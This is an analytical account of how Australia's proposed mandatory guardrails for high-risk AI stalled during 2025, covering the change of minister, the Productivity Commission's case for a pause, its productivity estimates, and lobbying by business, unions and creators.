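# The stalling of Australia's mandatory AI guardrails in 2025

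## The guardrails proposal and the change of minister, September 2024 to July 2025

In September 2024, Anthony Albanese's Labor government proposed ten mandatory guardrails for organisations that build or use high-risk artificial intelligence in Australia. It consulted on them but had not finished the work when it won re-election in May 2025. In December 2025 it dropped them and chose to rely on existing laws. By then the policy had a new minister, and the Productivity Commission, the government's independent economic adviser, had called for a pause, according to the Association of Corporate Counsel's *Australia has national AI plan*.

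Ed Husic, then minister for industry and science, began the work in 2023, about six months after the release of ChatGPT. After a first round of consultation, the government concluded that voluntary commitments from AI companies would not be enough to prevent harm. It appointed a temporary AI Expert Group, with members from law, ethics and technology, to advise on binding rules. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources then set out its proposals in *Safe and responsible AI in Australia* (2024), a consultation paper of nearly 70 pages.

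The department accepted that many laws already applied to AI, including privacy, consumer, discrimination and medical device law. But it objected that many of them put duties on the business that uses a system rather than the company that built it, and that they mostly apply after someone has been hurt. They also work badly when the injured person cannot find out what happened. A job applicant may not know that software assessed her, let alone why it gave her a low score. The guardrails would have kept the existing laws and added duties that applied before a system reached the public.

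### Which AI counted as high-risk

The new duties would not have applied to most uses of AI. To decide whether a use was high-risk, an organisation would have had to consider the danger to people's human rights, physical or mental health and safety, and legal position or reputation. It would also have had to consider harm to groups, including cultural groups, and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. Finally, it would have had to judge how severe and widespread these harms might be.

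That last judgement matters most, since almost any software could harm somebody a little. The department gave no numerical cut-off. It preferred general principles to a fixed list of high-risk uses, the approach taken by the EU AI Act and a Canadian bill of the time, because a list can include harmless uses and miss new ones. This left businesses to work out for themselves whether a use was high-risk. The department's workplace examples give some idea of where it would have drawn the line. Software that decides whether a candidate is suitable for a job was high-risk. An automatic rostering system could be, for instance if it ignored an employee's caring duties. A program that fills in payroll forms from existing timesheets was unlikely to be.

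The department treated general-purpose AI differently, proposing to apply the guardrails to all such models by default, whatever their use. These models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT, can be used for many tasks, and nobody can list in advance everything people will do with them. The department reasoned that by the time a particular harm becomes foreseeable, it may be too late to prevent it.

The paper is not quite consistent in defining the category. One passage limits it to "advanced, highly-capable" models, while a later one covers every model that can be used, or adapted, for a variety of purposes. The broader wording would include a small free model that a hobbyist could adapt. The department seems to have known that it had not settled the matter, since it asked respondents whether to set a threshold based on the computation used in training, with 10^25 or 10^26 operations as examples.

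### What the ten guardrails required

Four of the ten duties concerned who is accountable for a system and how they show that they have complied. An organisation would have had to publish an accountability process, run a risk management process, keep records for outside scrutiny, and complete a conformity assessment, a formal check that it has met all the other duties. The department left open whether developers could do this check themselves or would need an outside body or a regulator to do it.

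Another three guardrails would have required organisations to secure the system and check the quality and origin of its data, to test it before release and monitor it afterwards, and to make sure that a human could understand it and step in. Developers of general-purpose models would also have had to attack their own models deliberately to look for dangerous capabilities, and anyone training a large model with potentially dangerous capabilities would have had to disclose the training run to the government.

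One duty would have required organisations to tell people when AI was making decisions about them or talking to them, and another would have required organisations to give them a way to challenge the result. The remaining duty would have required companies along the supply chain to share what they knew about a system's data, limits and failures.

On the day of the launch, Husic also released the Voluntary AI Safety Standard, a non-binding set of ten guardrails that businesses could adopt immediately. A briefing from the library of the Parliament of Australia describes the two sets as largely the same, with the conformity assessment a key difference. Under the mandatory version, a company would have had to demonstrate that it had behaved responsibly, not just say so. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' transcript, *Press conference on AI guardrails policy*, Husic said that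 about 80 per cent of businesses believed they were doing the right thing on AI, but less than a third were following best practice. He offered the standard as a way to close that gap, but the gap is also a reason to doubt that good intentions would be enough, which suggests why the requirement to demonstrate responsible behaviour mattered.

### A hiring tool under the guardrails

At the launch, Husic used hiring as an example of high-risk AI. The department cited a known case of the danger, an Amazon hiring program, since abandoned, that favoured men over women. Hiring also shows how the duties would have been divided if, for example, a software company sold a tool that reads CVs and ranks applicants to a retailer filling shop jobs.

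The software company is the developer. It would have had to examine the CVs and hiring decisions it used for training, record where they came from, and look for bias in them. It would have had to choose performance measures and test the tool against them. The department's example of this duty was a developer comparing the accuracy of facial recognition across social groups. The equivalent here would be to check whether the tool ranks equally qualified women and men alike. The company would also have had to design the tool so that a recruiter could understand a ranking and overrule it, and give the retailer a plain account of what the tool could and could not do. It would have had to do all this, and complete a conformity assessment supported by technical records, before the first sale.

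The retailer is the deployer, so its duties involved less engineering and more work with people. It would have had to name who was responsible for the tool, follow the developer's instructions, and watch for problems specific to its own hiring. Its recruiters would have needed enough training to question a ranking. The retailer would have had to tell applicants that AI was helping to decide their applications, and give rejected applicants a way to complain and enough information to do so effectively. If it noticed the tool ranking older applicants lower, it would have had to tell the developer.

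The division was less clear if the retailer modified the tool. Retraining it on the retailer's own past hires might have required a new conformity assessment, and might even have made the retailer a developer under the law. The EU AI Act treats a business that substantially modifies a high-risk system as a developer, but the Australian department had only a draft definition and asked for advice on where to set the threshold.

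### Three ways to make the duties law

The department offered three legal routes, and they differed above all in whether the rules could reach the company that builds the AI.

The most modest option was to amend existing laws one area at a time. Businesses and regulators know those laws, and the government could learn as it went. But each regulator might write the guardrails differently or give them low priority. More seriously, duties that apply before a product is sold could only go into regimes that already allow for them, such as the one for medicines and medical devices. For the hiring tool, this would probably have meant new obligations for the retailer and few for the software company.

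A framework law would have set the same definitions and guardrails for the whole country. It would have had no force until Parliament amended other laws to refer to it. Existing regulators would then have enforced it with the powers and penalties they already had. This would have removed the inconsistency but left most of the gaps.

An AI Act, a single law covering AI across the whole economy, would have bound developers and deployers directly, with an independent regulator to enforce it. A bank or a hospital could have ended up answering to two regulators for the same system, so the department proposed exempting areas where existing rules were already as strict. It also admitted that finding or building a regulator would take time and money. The department did not formally choose between the three routes, but its comparison seemed to favour the AI Act, which it credited with full coverage,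 while it warned that amending laws piecemeal would probably make the existing gaps worse.

### How far the plan had got by the election

Husic allowed four weeks for consultation. Reporters asked whether there would be fines, whether he wanted the rules in place the following year, and whether they would bind overseas companies. He gave no firm answer to any of these questions, but said that governments needed "some sort of enforceable framework".

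Parliamentary committees mostly urged the minister to proceed. In November 2024 a Senate committee recommended dedicated, economy-wide legislation for high-risk AI. According to *AI regulation in Australia* (2024), the committee wanted large language models explicitly included on the high-risk list and risks to workers covered. In their *Dissenting report*, the opposition senators McGrath and Reynolds did not rule out an AI Act but thought economy-wide guardrails should be a "last resort". On 11 February 2025 a House of Representatives committee asked for AI used in recruitment, pay and training to count as high-risk, according to the law firm Holding Redlich.

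In January 2025 Husic said the government was in "the final stages" of the work. That month Donald Trump returned to office and repealed President Biden's executive order on AI, which the department had cited as a precedent for making developers disclose large training runs. In February the United States declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit, and Trump signed a memorandum warning against "disproportionate" foreign regulation of American technology companies. Most of the large developers that an Australian law would have had to cover were American.

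James Riley, editorial director of the technology policy outlet InnovationAus, then wrote that the government had paused work on the guardrails because the Trump administration was heading in the opposite direction (*Husic's AI regulatory plans upended by freewheeling Trump*).

The story had appeared by 26 March 2025, when the digital rights group Electronic Frontiers Australia responded to it in *EFA Calls for Urgent Legislative Action on AI Safety* (2025). The response came more than five weeks before the 3 May election and nearly seven weeks before Husic left office.

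Fraser, a legal scholar at Queensland University of Technology, gives a different account, writing that the process "evaporated" when Tim Ayres replaced Husic. If Riley was right, it had stalled while Husic was still in charge, so the change of minister cannot have been the original cause. However, the three reports of the pause all depend on InnovationAus. Electronic Frontiers Australia relied on it, and the trade site ChannelLife Australia, in *Australia pauses AI regulation plans amid safety concerns* (2025), relied on both. ABC News (2026) reported that Husic later blamed fear of provoking Trump, which fits Riley's explanation. Most likely, the work slowed before the election and then lost the one minister with a strong reason to restart it. Under either account, Husic left a detailed proposal but no enforceable rules.

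### Husic out, Ayres in

Labor won the election comfortably, but Husic lost his place in the ministry through a deal between the party's factions, the organised internal groups that bargain over ministerial posts. His term ended on 12 May 2025. In a television interview, Husic called the deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, a "factional assassin" and said his own outspokenness on the war in Gaza had contributed to his removal.

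That account does not involve AI regulation, but Riley adds in *Ed Husic* that many in the technology industry had expected Husic to lose the portfolio, if not his place in the ministry. In Riley's view, Husic's office had spent two years on quantum computing, including a badly handled $940 million investment in the company PsiQuantum, and had then put all its attention on regulating AI rather than building an AI industry. Riley also thought that poor management and soured relationships made the demotion easier. So there was already support for a minister with different priorities.

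Ayres, a senator and former manufacturing union official, became minister for industry and innovation and minister for science. Andrew Charlton became assistant minister for science, technology and the digital economy. On 14 May, which the campaign group Australians for AI Safety described as Ayres's first day in the job, both received an open letter from hundreds of AI experts, public figures and other citizens. The group's press release, *New Industry Ministers Receive Call to Action from AI Experts* (2025), lists two requests, an AI Act and an AI Safety Institute. Husic had promised a public body of the second kind at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, and the group said that every other signatory had kept that promise. It called Husic slow on both the Act and the institute.

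The campaigners tailored their case to a government preoccupied with productivity, arguing that safety rules would speed up adoption because people will not use AI they do not trust. They cited a KPMG study in which only a third of Australians trusted AI and 78 per cent wanted stronger government regulation. The survey is good evidence that the public wanted rules, but weaker evidence that businesses were delaying adoption until they had them. Three weeks after the campaigners made their case, Ayres released figures that put adoption among small and medium-sized firms above 40 per cent and rising, with no guardrails in force.

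Ayres gave his first major speech as minister on 3 June, at a summit run by the *Australian Financial Review*. He said Australia had to "lean in" to AI to raise productivity and living standards, and should "realise the opportunities where we can and regulate where we must", Information Age reported. He also promised to work with unions to give workers more say in how employers introduce AI. Husic, now a backbencher, told the same event that the existing rules were a "Swiss cheese landscape". He said Australia should at least have its own AI Act, but doubted it would get one in that term of parliament.

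Three days later the broadcaster Sally Sara asked Ayres what an AI Act should do. In the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' transcript, *Interview with Sally Sara, Radio National Breakfast*, he began with economic growth and data centres before turning to risk. When Sara asked whether he could guarantee legislation within the term, he replied that the framework would "take time to get it right". He conceded that "there may be a requirement to change our laws", but moved straight on to making existing regulators more capable, with financial scams as his example. This was quite different from Husic's position, because more capable regulators would still be enforcing existing duties, not the new ones that an AI Act would have imposed on companies that build AI.

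Treasurer Jim Chalmers expressed a similar view that month, saying he would work with Ayres and Charlton to "capitalise on the huge gains on offer, not just set guardrails". In late June Ayres told Smith, in *Minister Tim Ayres says job fears shouldn’t hold Australia back*, that no country favoured leaving AI completely unregulated, and that he wanted to consult colleagues before deciding on regulation or legislation. He repeated that his instinct was to lean into the opportunity. He promised the "right outcome in short order" but declined to set a timeframe.

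## The Productivity Commission's case for a pause, August 2025

On 5 August 2025, about six weeks after Ayres declined to set a timeframe, the government's own economic adviser, the Productivity Commission, recommended pausing work on the mandatory guardrails. Commissioners Stephen King and Julie Abramson made the case in an interim report, *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025). Treasurer Jim Chalmers had requested it in December 2024 as one of five inquiries into raising productivity growth, which had been slower in the decade to 2020 than in any other decade for 60 years. The commissioners accepted that governments should prevent serious harm, but wanted this done at the lowest possible cost.

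### From old harms to a last resort

The Productivity Commission argued that few of AI's risks are wholly new. People faked images and spread propaganda long before generative AI, which lets them do both more cheaply and on a larger scale. The Commission therefore thought regulators should target the extra harm that AI adds, and begin with the law that already covers the harm.

King and Abramson used this to propose a sequence of steps. Regulators who know each field should first conduct gap analyses, asking how people use AI there, whether it raises the risk of serious harm, and whether existing rules deal with that risk. If the rules fall short, the government should improve guidance and enforcement or amend the law. If that is not enough, it should try technology-neutral regulation, and it should regulate AI specifically only if that fails too. The commissioners' example of technology-neutral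 regulation was a 2024 change to the Criminal Code, which Parliament made in response to sexual deepfakes but which covers sharing any sexual image without consent, real or fake.

The Commission made three draft recommendations. Recommendation 1.1 was for the government to complete, publish and act on the reviews already under way and start any missing ones immediately. Recommendation 1.2 made AI-specific regulation a last resort, for cases where existing frameworks cannot be adapted sufficiently and technology-neutral rules are not feasible. Recommendation 1.3 applied the same test to the mandatory guardrails and called for a pause on them until the reviews were complete.

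The opening claim is loose, because the commissioners did not explain which familiar harm loss of control over AI systems resembles, though they had just listed it among the harms identified in the International AI Safety Report. Writing for the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, Davis, Sacher and Santow (2025) agreed in *Submission to the Productivity Commission* that regulators should focus on additional risk. But they thought AI might create some new harms too, such as widespread loss of skills among people who rely on language models. Digital Rights Watch, a charity, argued in *Submission to the Productivity Commission regarding Harnessing Data and Digital Technology* (2025) that AI has features no existing law anticipates, including its training data and its reliance on probabilities to make decisions.

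A person can accept the last-resort test and still oppose the pause. The Law Council of Australia's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) supported recommendations 1.1 and 1.2, and preferred targeted changes over a comprehensive AI Act. But the council, which represents the legal profession, opposed 1.3 because it thought the technology was moving too fast to wait. It wanted work on the guardrails to continue as a priority. These positions are consistent because officials can draft guardrails while regulators review their own laws, and use the reviews to narrow the draft.

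It was also unclear when the pause would end. Under recommendation 1.3, it would end once the reviews were complete, but elsewhere the Productivity Commission wanted the government to act on them first. The Commission set no deadline and did not list the reviews required. By then the health department and the medicines regulator had completed theirs. The Treasury had not published its review of consumer law, and work on copyright was continuing. The central bank and the banking regulator were monitoring AI but had announced no public reviews.

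Davis and colleagues called reviewing the whole body of Australian law an unnecessary and "Herculean task". They proposed a quick review of the most serious harms, in parallel with the guardrails. Digital Rights Watch expected amending privacy, consumer and discrimination law one at a time to be slow and politically contested, and wanted a moratorium on high-risk uses in the meantime.

Some of the gaps were already known, because the department's 2024 paper had started from the weaknesses of existing law. The Law Council of Australia's *Introducing Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) had noted this premise and called the paper thoughtfully prepared. Davis and colleagues added two reforms that needed no further review: the unfinished overhaul of privacy law, and a framework for automated government decisions, which a royal commission had recommended after Robodebt, a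 scheme that used a crude algorithm to issue welfare debts. Still, the commissioners had some reason to want more detail, because a drafter cannot work out from a general account of the law's weaknesses which section of which act to change.

### Medical devices and the problem of duplication

King and Abramson divided high-risk uses of AI into three types. Existing law can control the first type, in which they included privacy, though it may need amendment. New technology-neutral rules can control the second, which includes sexual deepfakes. The third needs rules written for AI. The Productivity Commission's main complaint was that the guardrails would apply to all three types, so many companies would have to satisfy two sets of rules to achieve the same result.

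The Commission used medical devices as an example. A company that sells software for finding tumours in scans must already satisfy the Therapeutic Goods Administration, which regulates medicines and medical devices, to sell it lawfully in Australia. The regulator had just reviewed its rules and, according to the Commission, found close parallels to all ten guardrails. A company that followed those rules would probably already meet the guardrails' aims. If the guardrails became law, it would have to prove its compliance twice without making patients any safer.

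This is a convincing case of duplication, but medical devices are not typical. Their rules already apply before sale, so the scan company might well have qualified for the department's proposed exemption for strictly regulated areas. The company selling software that ranks job applicants has no such regulator to satisfy before its first sale, and the guardrails would have given it new duties. The review found that even in medicine, some legal definitions might need to change to cover AI products.

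The three types also make the argument look more settled than it was. The Commission wrote that other mechanisms could "by definition" deal with the first two, but this was true only because it had defined them that way. Nobody yet knew how many real uses belonged in each group, which was the reason for the gap analyses. A law that needs amending to control a risk also gives no protection from that risk until Parliament amends it.

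### General-purpose models

The Productivity Commission also objected to treating general-purpose AI above some level of capability as high-risk by default. Depending on where the government set the threshold, this could have covered ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, even if existing law dealt well with their uses. The commissioners seem to have misunderstood one possible threshold. They described it as how many calculations a system can perform per second, but the department's figures referred to the total computation used to train a model.

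King and Abramson reported the department's reason for the default, that nobody can foresee every use of such a model, but did not rebut it. Unforeseen uses are hard to address with their own method, gap analysis, because it starts from a particular use and identifies which law applies. The medicines regulator can examine a chatbot that gives a diagnosis, and the consumer regulator can examine one that misleads a shopper. Neither has an obvious reason to examine the underlying model for dangerous abilities that no product yet uses.

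Davis and colleagues similarly objected that sector-by-sector reform would leave harms that cut across sectors unaddressed and could produce conflicting rules. They wanted a version of the framework law, one of the department's three options, that would let other laws depart from its definitions and duties where necessary. It would also presume that whoever is responsible for a decision made with AI is legally liable for its effects, unless they show otherwise. Their proposal would avoid some of the duplication that concerned the Commission, but it would still regulate AI across the economy.

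### Uncertainty and foreign rules

The department had promised that guardrails would make the law clearer for business. The Productivity Commission predicted the opposite, because new rules would overlap with old ones and companies might not know what the new rules meant until courts had interpreted them. It said that even the threat of onerous rules could lead firms to put off investing.

The commissioners cited three participants in the inquiry. The Australian Information Industry Association complained of a "wait-and-see" effect on investment. MYOB, a software company, wanted to know what was happening to the guardrails, when they might arrive and who would be liable. Montu, a company concerned with AI in healthcare, feared overregulation but said a lack of clear rules carried risks too. Most of this is frustration with an unfinished process, which the government could have relieved by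 either finishing or abandoning the guardrails. A pause with no end date would do neither, and Davis and colleagues argued that it would prolong the uncertainty.

The Productivity Commission proposed that the government declare a strong preference for existing and technology-neutral law, so that firms could all but rule out an expensive economy-wide regime. MYOB would still not know who is liable when an AI product fails.

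King and Abramson admitted that it was "difficult to know" how far these concerns had reduced investment, because there was little evidence comparing Australia with other countries. Their evidence was mixed. Australia ranked in the top ten for visits to ChatGPT per person, but a Deloitte survey found that Australians used AI less than the Asia-Pacific average. As evidence that regulation can do damage, they cited the European Union's data protection law, after which investment in European technology ventures fell by 24 per cent relative to the United States. This shows that a badly designed law can be costly, but it concerns a different law. Davis and colleagues also objected that the Commission had counted the costs of that law but not the harms it prevented.

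Finally, the commissioners thought Australia should be a "regulation taker", adopting standards that larger economies set, because it imports much of its AI and its own developers want to sell abroad. Since those economies did not agree, and few had passed laws specific to AI, the commissioners saw little reason for Australia to act early. But that disagreement also leaves Australia without a common standard to adopt. Davis and colleagues pointed out that Australians cannot count on foreign laws to protect them. Meta let its European users refuse to have their data used to train AI, but did not offer Australians the same choice because no Australian law required it. Foreign rules also would not bind an Australian company that sells only at home.

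### Where the $116 billion comes from

The best-known figure in the interim report was a $116 billion economic gain from AI. It depends on two measures of productivity. Multifactor productivity is how much an economy produces from a given combination of labour and capital, such as buildings and machines. Labour productivity is output per hour of work. Published studies estimate that AI will raise multifactor productivity by between 0.5 and 13 per cent over ten years. The Productivity Commission judged a gain of at least 2.3 per cent likely.

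It reached that figure by revising the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate, which was the most pessimistic. The method multiplies the share of the economy that AI affects by the productivity gain in that share.

| | Acemoglu | Productivity Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI could help with | 20% | 20% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 70% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | 14% |
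| Productivity gain in that share | 11.5% | 16.4% |
| Gain across the economy over ten years | 0.53% | 2.3% |

Most of the difference comes from the second row. Acemoglu's 23 per cent came from a study of what individual firms could profitably automate at 2022 computing prices. The Commission expected prices to keep falling and many firms to buy ready-made tools. It assumed that half of all adoption would involve such tools and the other half custom systems. It also assumed that ready-made tools would pay for themselves in 90 per cent of cases and custom systems in 50 per cent, which gives an average of 70 per cent.

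The Commission's estimate of the productivity gain in affected tasks starts from evidence that AI saves 21.5 per cent of the labour they need. If AI saves only labour, the multifactor productivity gain is 11.4 per cent, because labour accounts for 53 per cent of the economy's income. If AI also helps workers get more out of capital, such as a programmer's laptop and office, the gain is the full 21.5 per cent. The Commission assumed an even split between the two cases, which gives 16.4 per cent.

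Dividing the 2.3 per cent by labour's 53 per cent share of income gives a rise in labour productivity of about 4.3 per cent. If population and working hours stay the same, GDP rises by the same percentage. Australia's GDP was $2.67 trillion in 2023–24, so a 4.3 per cent rise is roughly $116 billion, or $4,300 per person.

The $116 billion is a yearly figure. Once the full ten-year gain has arrived, an economy of today's size would produce about that much more each year than it would without AI. The Commission's launch page for *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) obscured this by saying AI would probably add more than $116 billion to economic activity "over the next decade", and Information Age's *AI laws should be a last resort* used similar wording. Davis and colleagues took the figure for a ten-year total. If the gain built up in ten equal yearly steps, that total would be closer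 to $640 billion, so the misreading made AI's benefits look smaller than the Commission had estimated.

The $116 billion is the Productivity Commission's estimate of the gain from AI, not of the cost of the guardrails. The Commission stated in its appendix that it had not been able to estimate the effect of AI reforms directly. It did not estimate what the guardrails would cost, and nothing in its calculation represents regulation. If guardrails reduced the gain, they would probably do so by lowering the 70 per cent adoption rate used in the calculation. By the Commission's formula, each percentage point lost would reduce the gain by about $1.7 billion a year. The Commission did not estimate how many points, if any, the guardrails would take away, so its figure shows that slowing AI down could be expensive but not that the guardrails would slow it down.

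The Commission also did not estimate what AI's harms might cost. Davis and colleagues thought it could have tried. They cited Robodebt, which was supposed to save the government $1.7 billion and led to $2.4 billion in payouts. They acknowledged that Robodebt was not AI, but used it to show what automated decisions can cost when nobody checks them properly.

### The Commission's answer in December

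King and Abramson signed the final version of the Productivity Commission's *Harnessing data and digital technology* (2025) on 10 December, and the Commission released it on 19 December, according to Mallesons' *Productivity Commission releases final report into Harnessing Data and Digital Technologies*. By then the government had dropped the guardrails. The commissioners welcomed that decision, but their answers to the critics came too late to affect it.

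The Commission dropped the separate recommendation 1.3 from its final report because there was nothing left to pause. It also reworded recommendation 1.2. The draft accepted AI-specific rules only if technology-neutral ones were not feasible. The final version also allows them where technology-neutral rules "cannot adequately mitigate the risk of harm", so a workable but weak general rule no longer prevents them. But the new text also explicitly applies the last-resort test to whole-of-economy regulation, with the EU AI Act and the mandatory guardrails as examples, which replaces the temporary pause with a standing presumption against the guardrails.

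The Productivity Commission reported that business groups had generally favoured waiting for the gap analyses, while unions, child safety organisations and digital rights groups wanted dedicated legislation. The Human Technology Institute had proposed drafting the guardrails alongside a quick review. The commission responded by arguing that if the guardrails were designed before the reviews were finished, companies could not learn from them how the new duties fitted with the old ones. This is a good reason not to pass the guardrails before the reviews are done, but a weaker reason to reject the institute's proposal.

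The commissioners specified what the reviews should look for. AI might create a harm that the law does not cover, or one that the law covers in wording that does not fit AI. The Treasury's completed review had found such wording in consumer law, where the definition of "manufacturer" might need to change. AI might also make an offence such as fraud far more common, which could call for stronger enforcement or higher penalties. Or it might be hard to establish who is liable, for instance because nobody can explain how a system reached its decision. The Commission conceded that guardrails might solve some of these liability problems, but thought them too rigid as a general solution.

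The Commission also complained that the guardrails regulated processes such as testing and record-keeping and so did not directly prevent harm. But if the medical device regulator's rules closely parallel all ten guardrails, they must regulate processes too, and the Commission had no objection to them.

The Commission was now more careful with some of its evidence, acknowledging that most studies of the European data protection law were short-term and that firms might since have adapted. It added that even a 0.5 per cent multifactor productivity gain would be worth about $26 billion. It also compared AI laws across the OECD, a group of 38 mostly rich countries, and concluded that there was no consensus. Countries and American states with broad AI laws made up about 35 per cent of the group's GDP. However, the same comparison lists 23 of the 38 countries as having such laws, 22 of them through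 the EU AI Act.

The final report also contains an example that supports the case for mandatory guardrails. To show that technology-neutral law is sometimes not enough, the Productivity Commission cited cars. In addition to general rules against causing injury, Australia requires imported cars to meet design standards before anyone can drive them on its roads, because a design defect can hurt people however carefully they drive. The department had given much the same reason for placing duties on the developers of general-purpose AI models, and the commissioners did not explain why it should apply to cars but not to AI.

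## Lobbying and the Economic Reform Roundtable, June to August 2025

The Productivity Commission called for a pause two weeks before the Economic Reform Roundtable, a meeting on productivity that Chalmers led in the cabinet room at Parliament House from 19 to 21 August 2025. Attendance was by invitation only, according to Treasury (2025). In his *Opening remarks, Economic Reform Roundtable, Parliament House, Canberra* (2025), Chalmers told participants that ministers had decided in the cabinet room, soon after the election, to put productivity at the core of their second term.

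Chalmers reasoned that living standards cannot keep rising for long unless the economy becomes more productive. Inflation had fallen and unemployment was low, so he thought the government now had time for longer-term problems. AI was an obvious candidate for raising productivity. In *Accelerating Australia's AI Agenda* (2025), the Business Council of Australia, which represents large companies, quoted a 2019 estimate that automation, including but not limited to AI, could add $600 billion a year to the economy. Encouraging businesses to use AI also costs the government little, and Chalmers had asked for ideas it could afford.

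Husic had presented the guardrails mainly as protection from harm. Because the roundtable was about productivity, their supporters also had to show that the guardrails would not slow growth.

### Business wanted existing laws, except on copyright

The Business Council published its requests in June. *Big Business Claims AI Will Boost Productivity*, a newspaper report of 2 June, said the council was urging Albanese to avoid heavier regulation, and added that Labor's plans could cause a dispute with the Trump administration.

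The Business Council of Australia would accept a new law if a thorough review of existing laws found "clear and compelling evidence" of gaps. It had recommended that review in 2024 and thought the government had still not adequately completed it. The new law would be a framework law, one of the department's three options, under which existing regulators would apply common guardrails to high-risk uses. Companies would identify those uses themselves. The council opposed direct regulation of general-purpose models, which the EU AI Act imposes, but supported an independent AI Safety Institute, one of the two things safety campaigners had requested from Ayres in May.

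Some of the evidence in the council's report was thin. The report said existing laws solve "perhaps 80 per cent" of potential problems, but cited a Senate hearing transcript rather than a study. It also said Meta's Llama 4 models had reached the European Union 18 months late, although Meta had first released them only two months before the council published the report. Its other example was a delay to Apple's AI features, which it blamed on a different European law.

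The council wanted existing copyright law changed. Training a language model involves copying huge amounts of text, which generally requires the copyright owner's permission under Australian law. A text and data mining exception would let developers copy works for training without permission. The European Union has an exception that covers commercial developers, but only for works they can lawfully access, and owners can opt out. The council cited this exception as a model but did not say whether Australian authors should also be able to opt out. It also wanted to move work on copyright from the Attorney-General's Department, which it thought too focused on harm, to the industry department.

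Scott Farquhar, the Atlassian billionaire who chairs the Tech Council of Australia, an industry association, had made the same request at the National Press Club. He and other supporters argued that the change could bring billions of dollars of data centre investment. Not all of the Tech Council's members agreed. In a question submitted at one of the council's online meetings and seen by Capital Brief, someone complained that the focus on copyright would benefit only "a small segment" of members and could damage the council's reputation.

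### Unions wanted a say and creators wanted payment

The Australian Council of Trade Unions (ACTU), the national union federation, published its demands on 29 July in *Unions seek enforceable agreements on the use of AI* (2025). Employers would have to make an AI Implementation Agreement with their staff before introducing new AI. Each agreement would cover job security, retraining, privacy and openness about how the employer used AI. The ACTU wanted companies without an agreement to lose access to government contracts and research incentives. It also wanted an AI Act and a National AI Authority to support the system.

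The agreements were quite different from the guardrails, which would have applied to high-risk AI and given employees no power over whether their employer used it. The agreements would have covered any new AI at work, perhaps even the payroll program that the department thought unlikely to be high-risk. Joseph Mitchell, the ACTU's assistant secretary, argued that agreements would help productivity because workers will not embrace AI if they fear for their jobs.

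Critics called the proposal a union veto. The ACTU's release was ambiguous. One sentence described a duty to consult staff, which would leave the decision with the employer, and the next described a duty to reach agreement with them, which would let staff refuse. The opposition's James Paterson said that a veto would hold the economy back, though he also wanted "sensible regulation" of AI's risks, according to Startup Daily's *The Australian government is backing away from its AI regulation plans* (2025). The dispute probably hurt the guardrails' prospects, because it tied the case for an AI Act to an argument about union power. Marin-Guzman (2026) reported that the government ruled out a veto in April 2026.

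The Media, Entertainment and Arts Alliance (MEAA), a union for journalists, performers and other creative workers, also wanted an AI Act. In its submission to the roundtable, MEAA (2025) asked for an AI regulator, compulsory payment for work used to train AI, and protection for performers against unauthorised digital replicas. It objected that OpenAI's estimate of up to $115 billion in gains for Australia overlooked the damage to workers. Its representatives met members of parliament before the roundtable, according to MEAA's *Government must resist the demands of Big Tech on AI*.

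Creators' groups had a more immediate concern after 5 August, when the Productivity Commission's interim report asked for views on a copyright exception for text and data mining. The Commission did not recommend an exception, and it also raised the possibility of making licensing easier. According to MinterEllison's *Copyright and AI*, Commissioner King later told a Senate committee that copyright was a case study showing why Australia needed a gap analysis. But the case study drew much of the attention. The music industry body ARIA (2025) called an exception "ill-considered", and the Copyright Agency said it would favour multinational technology companies over Australian creative industries.

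Executives from News Corp and Nine Entertainment said the copyright exception would amount to theft. The ACTU's *Unions and media bosses align on protecting creative workers and their industries* (2025) welcomed them as allies. But the alliance was about copyright, and a publisher could oppose the exception without wanting an AI Act.

### The split in Labor

On 11 August the *Sydney Morning Herald* and *The Age* reported that Labor was about to drop the proposed AI laws. *Split in Albanese's Caucus as Government Moves to Abandon AI Laws* (Sakkal, 2025) relied on four government sources, including two ministers, who could not speak publicly. Sakkal wrote that Ayres was working on a lighter model that mostly used existing rules, to avoid red tape that might undermine Chalmers's focus on productivity. Anonymous sources sometimes leak a plan to test it or to promote their own side, but four months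 later the government did what these sources had predicted.

Husic told Sakkal that it took "exceptionally confident logic" to think a technology likely to affect the whole economy did not need an economy-wide approach. He preferred a solid framework from the start to what he called "Whac-A-Mole", in which the government responds to each harm as it appears and has to correct course later.

Senator Michelle Ananda-Rajah, who had researched using AI to diagnose disease before entering parliament, was "trenchantly opposed" to Husic's model. She argued that an AI Act would stifle a local industry before Australia had built one. She also supported the copyright exception because Australian developers would need Australian material to train their models.

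Ananda-Rajah's example was Maincode, a company building an Australian language model, but its chief executive, Dave Lemphers, did not seem to feel the threat she described. He opposed the copyright change and said AI firms were already taking content without paying properly for it. At a technology conference on 18 August, he said he was not worried about AI regulation affecting Maincode's work, Startup Daily reported. He expected any law to be either too broad to apply in practice or too narrow to affect the company. Lemphers did not support Husic's plan, however, because he wanted the government to support early developers first and work out rules with them afterwards.

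Other opponents of an AI Act told Sakkal that it would achieve little because Australia had no major AI firms within its jurisdiction. This objection is reasonable for rules about how companies train models overseas, but weaker for rules about how businesses use AI in Australia. A retailer that uses AI to rank job applicants in Sydney has to obey Australian law wherever the software comes from.

### What ministers said before the meeting

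On 6 August, the day after the Commission published its interim report, Chalmers said it would be a mistake either to let AI rip or to pretend to turn back the clock, and promised a "sensible middle path" (*Press conference, Canberra*, 2025). He said the Commission's broad directions were "largely consistent" with the ones he had set out the previous weekend. But when a reporter asked whether he would commit to the gap analysis, he declined to accept or reject individual recommendations.

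That evening, in his *Interview with Sarah Ferguson, 7.30, ABC* (2025), Chalmers would not say whether the government had dropped the idea of an AI Act. He said he took Husic's views very seriously, and that the choice between one act and several existing ones mattered less than the nature of the regulation. But that choice would largely determine whether the rules could reach AI developers.

Chalmers's "middle path" also gave little indication of which rules he wanted. He told Ferguson that there should be as much regulation as was needed to protect people and as little as possible to encourage innovation. Both Husic and the Business Council could have agreed with that. The council's chief executive, Bran Black, called the Commission's approach a "sensible middle ground" (Pollock, 2025, *Productivity Commission calls for less regulation to drive AI adoption*). The ACTU thought the Commission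 had swallowed the technology companies' arguments "hook, line and sinker".

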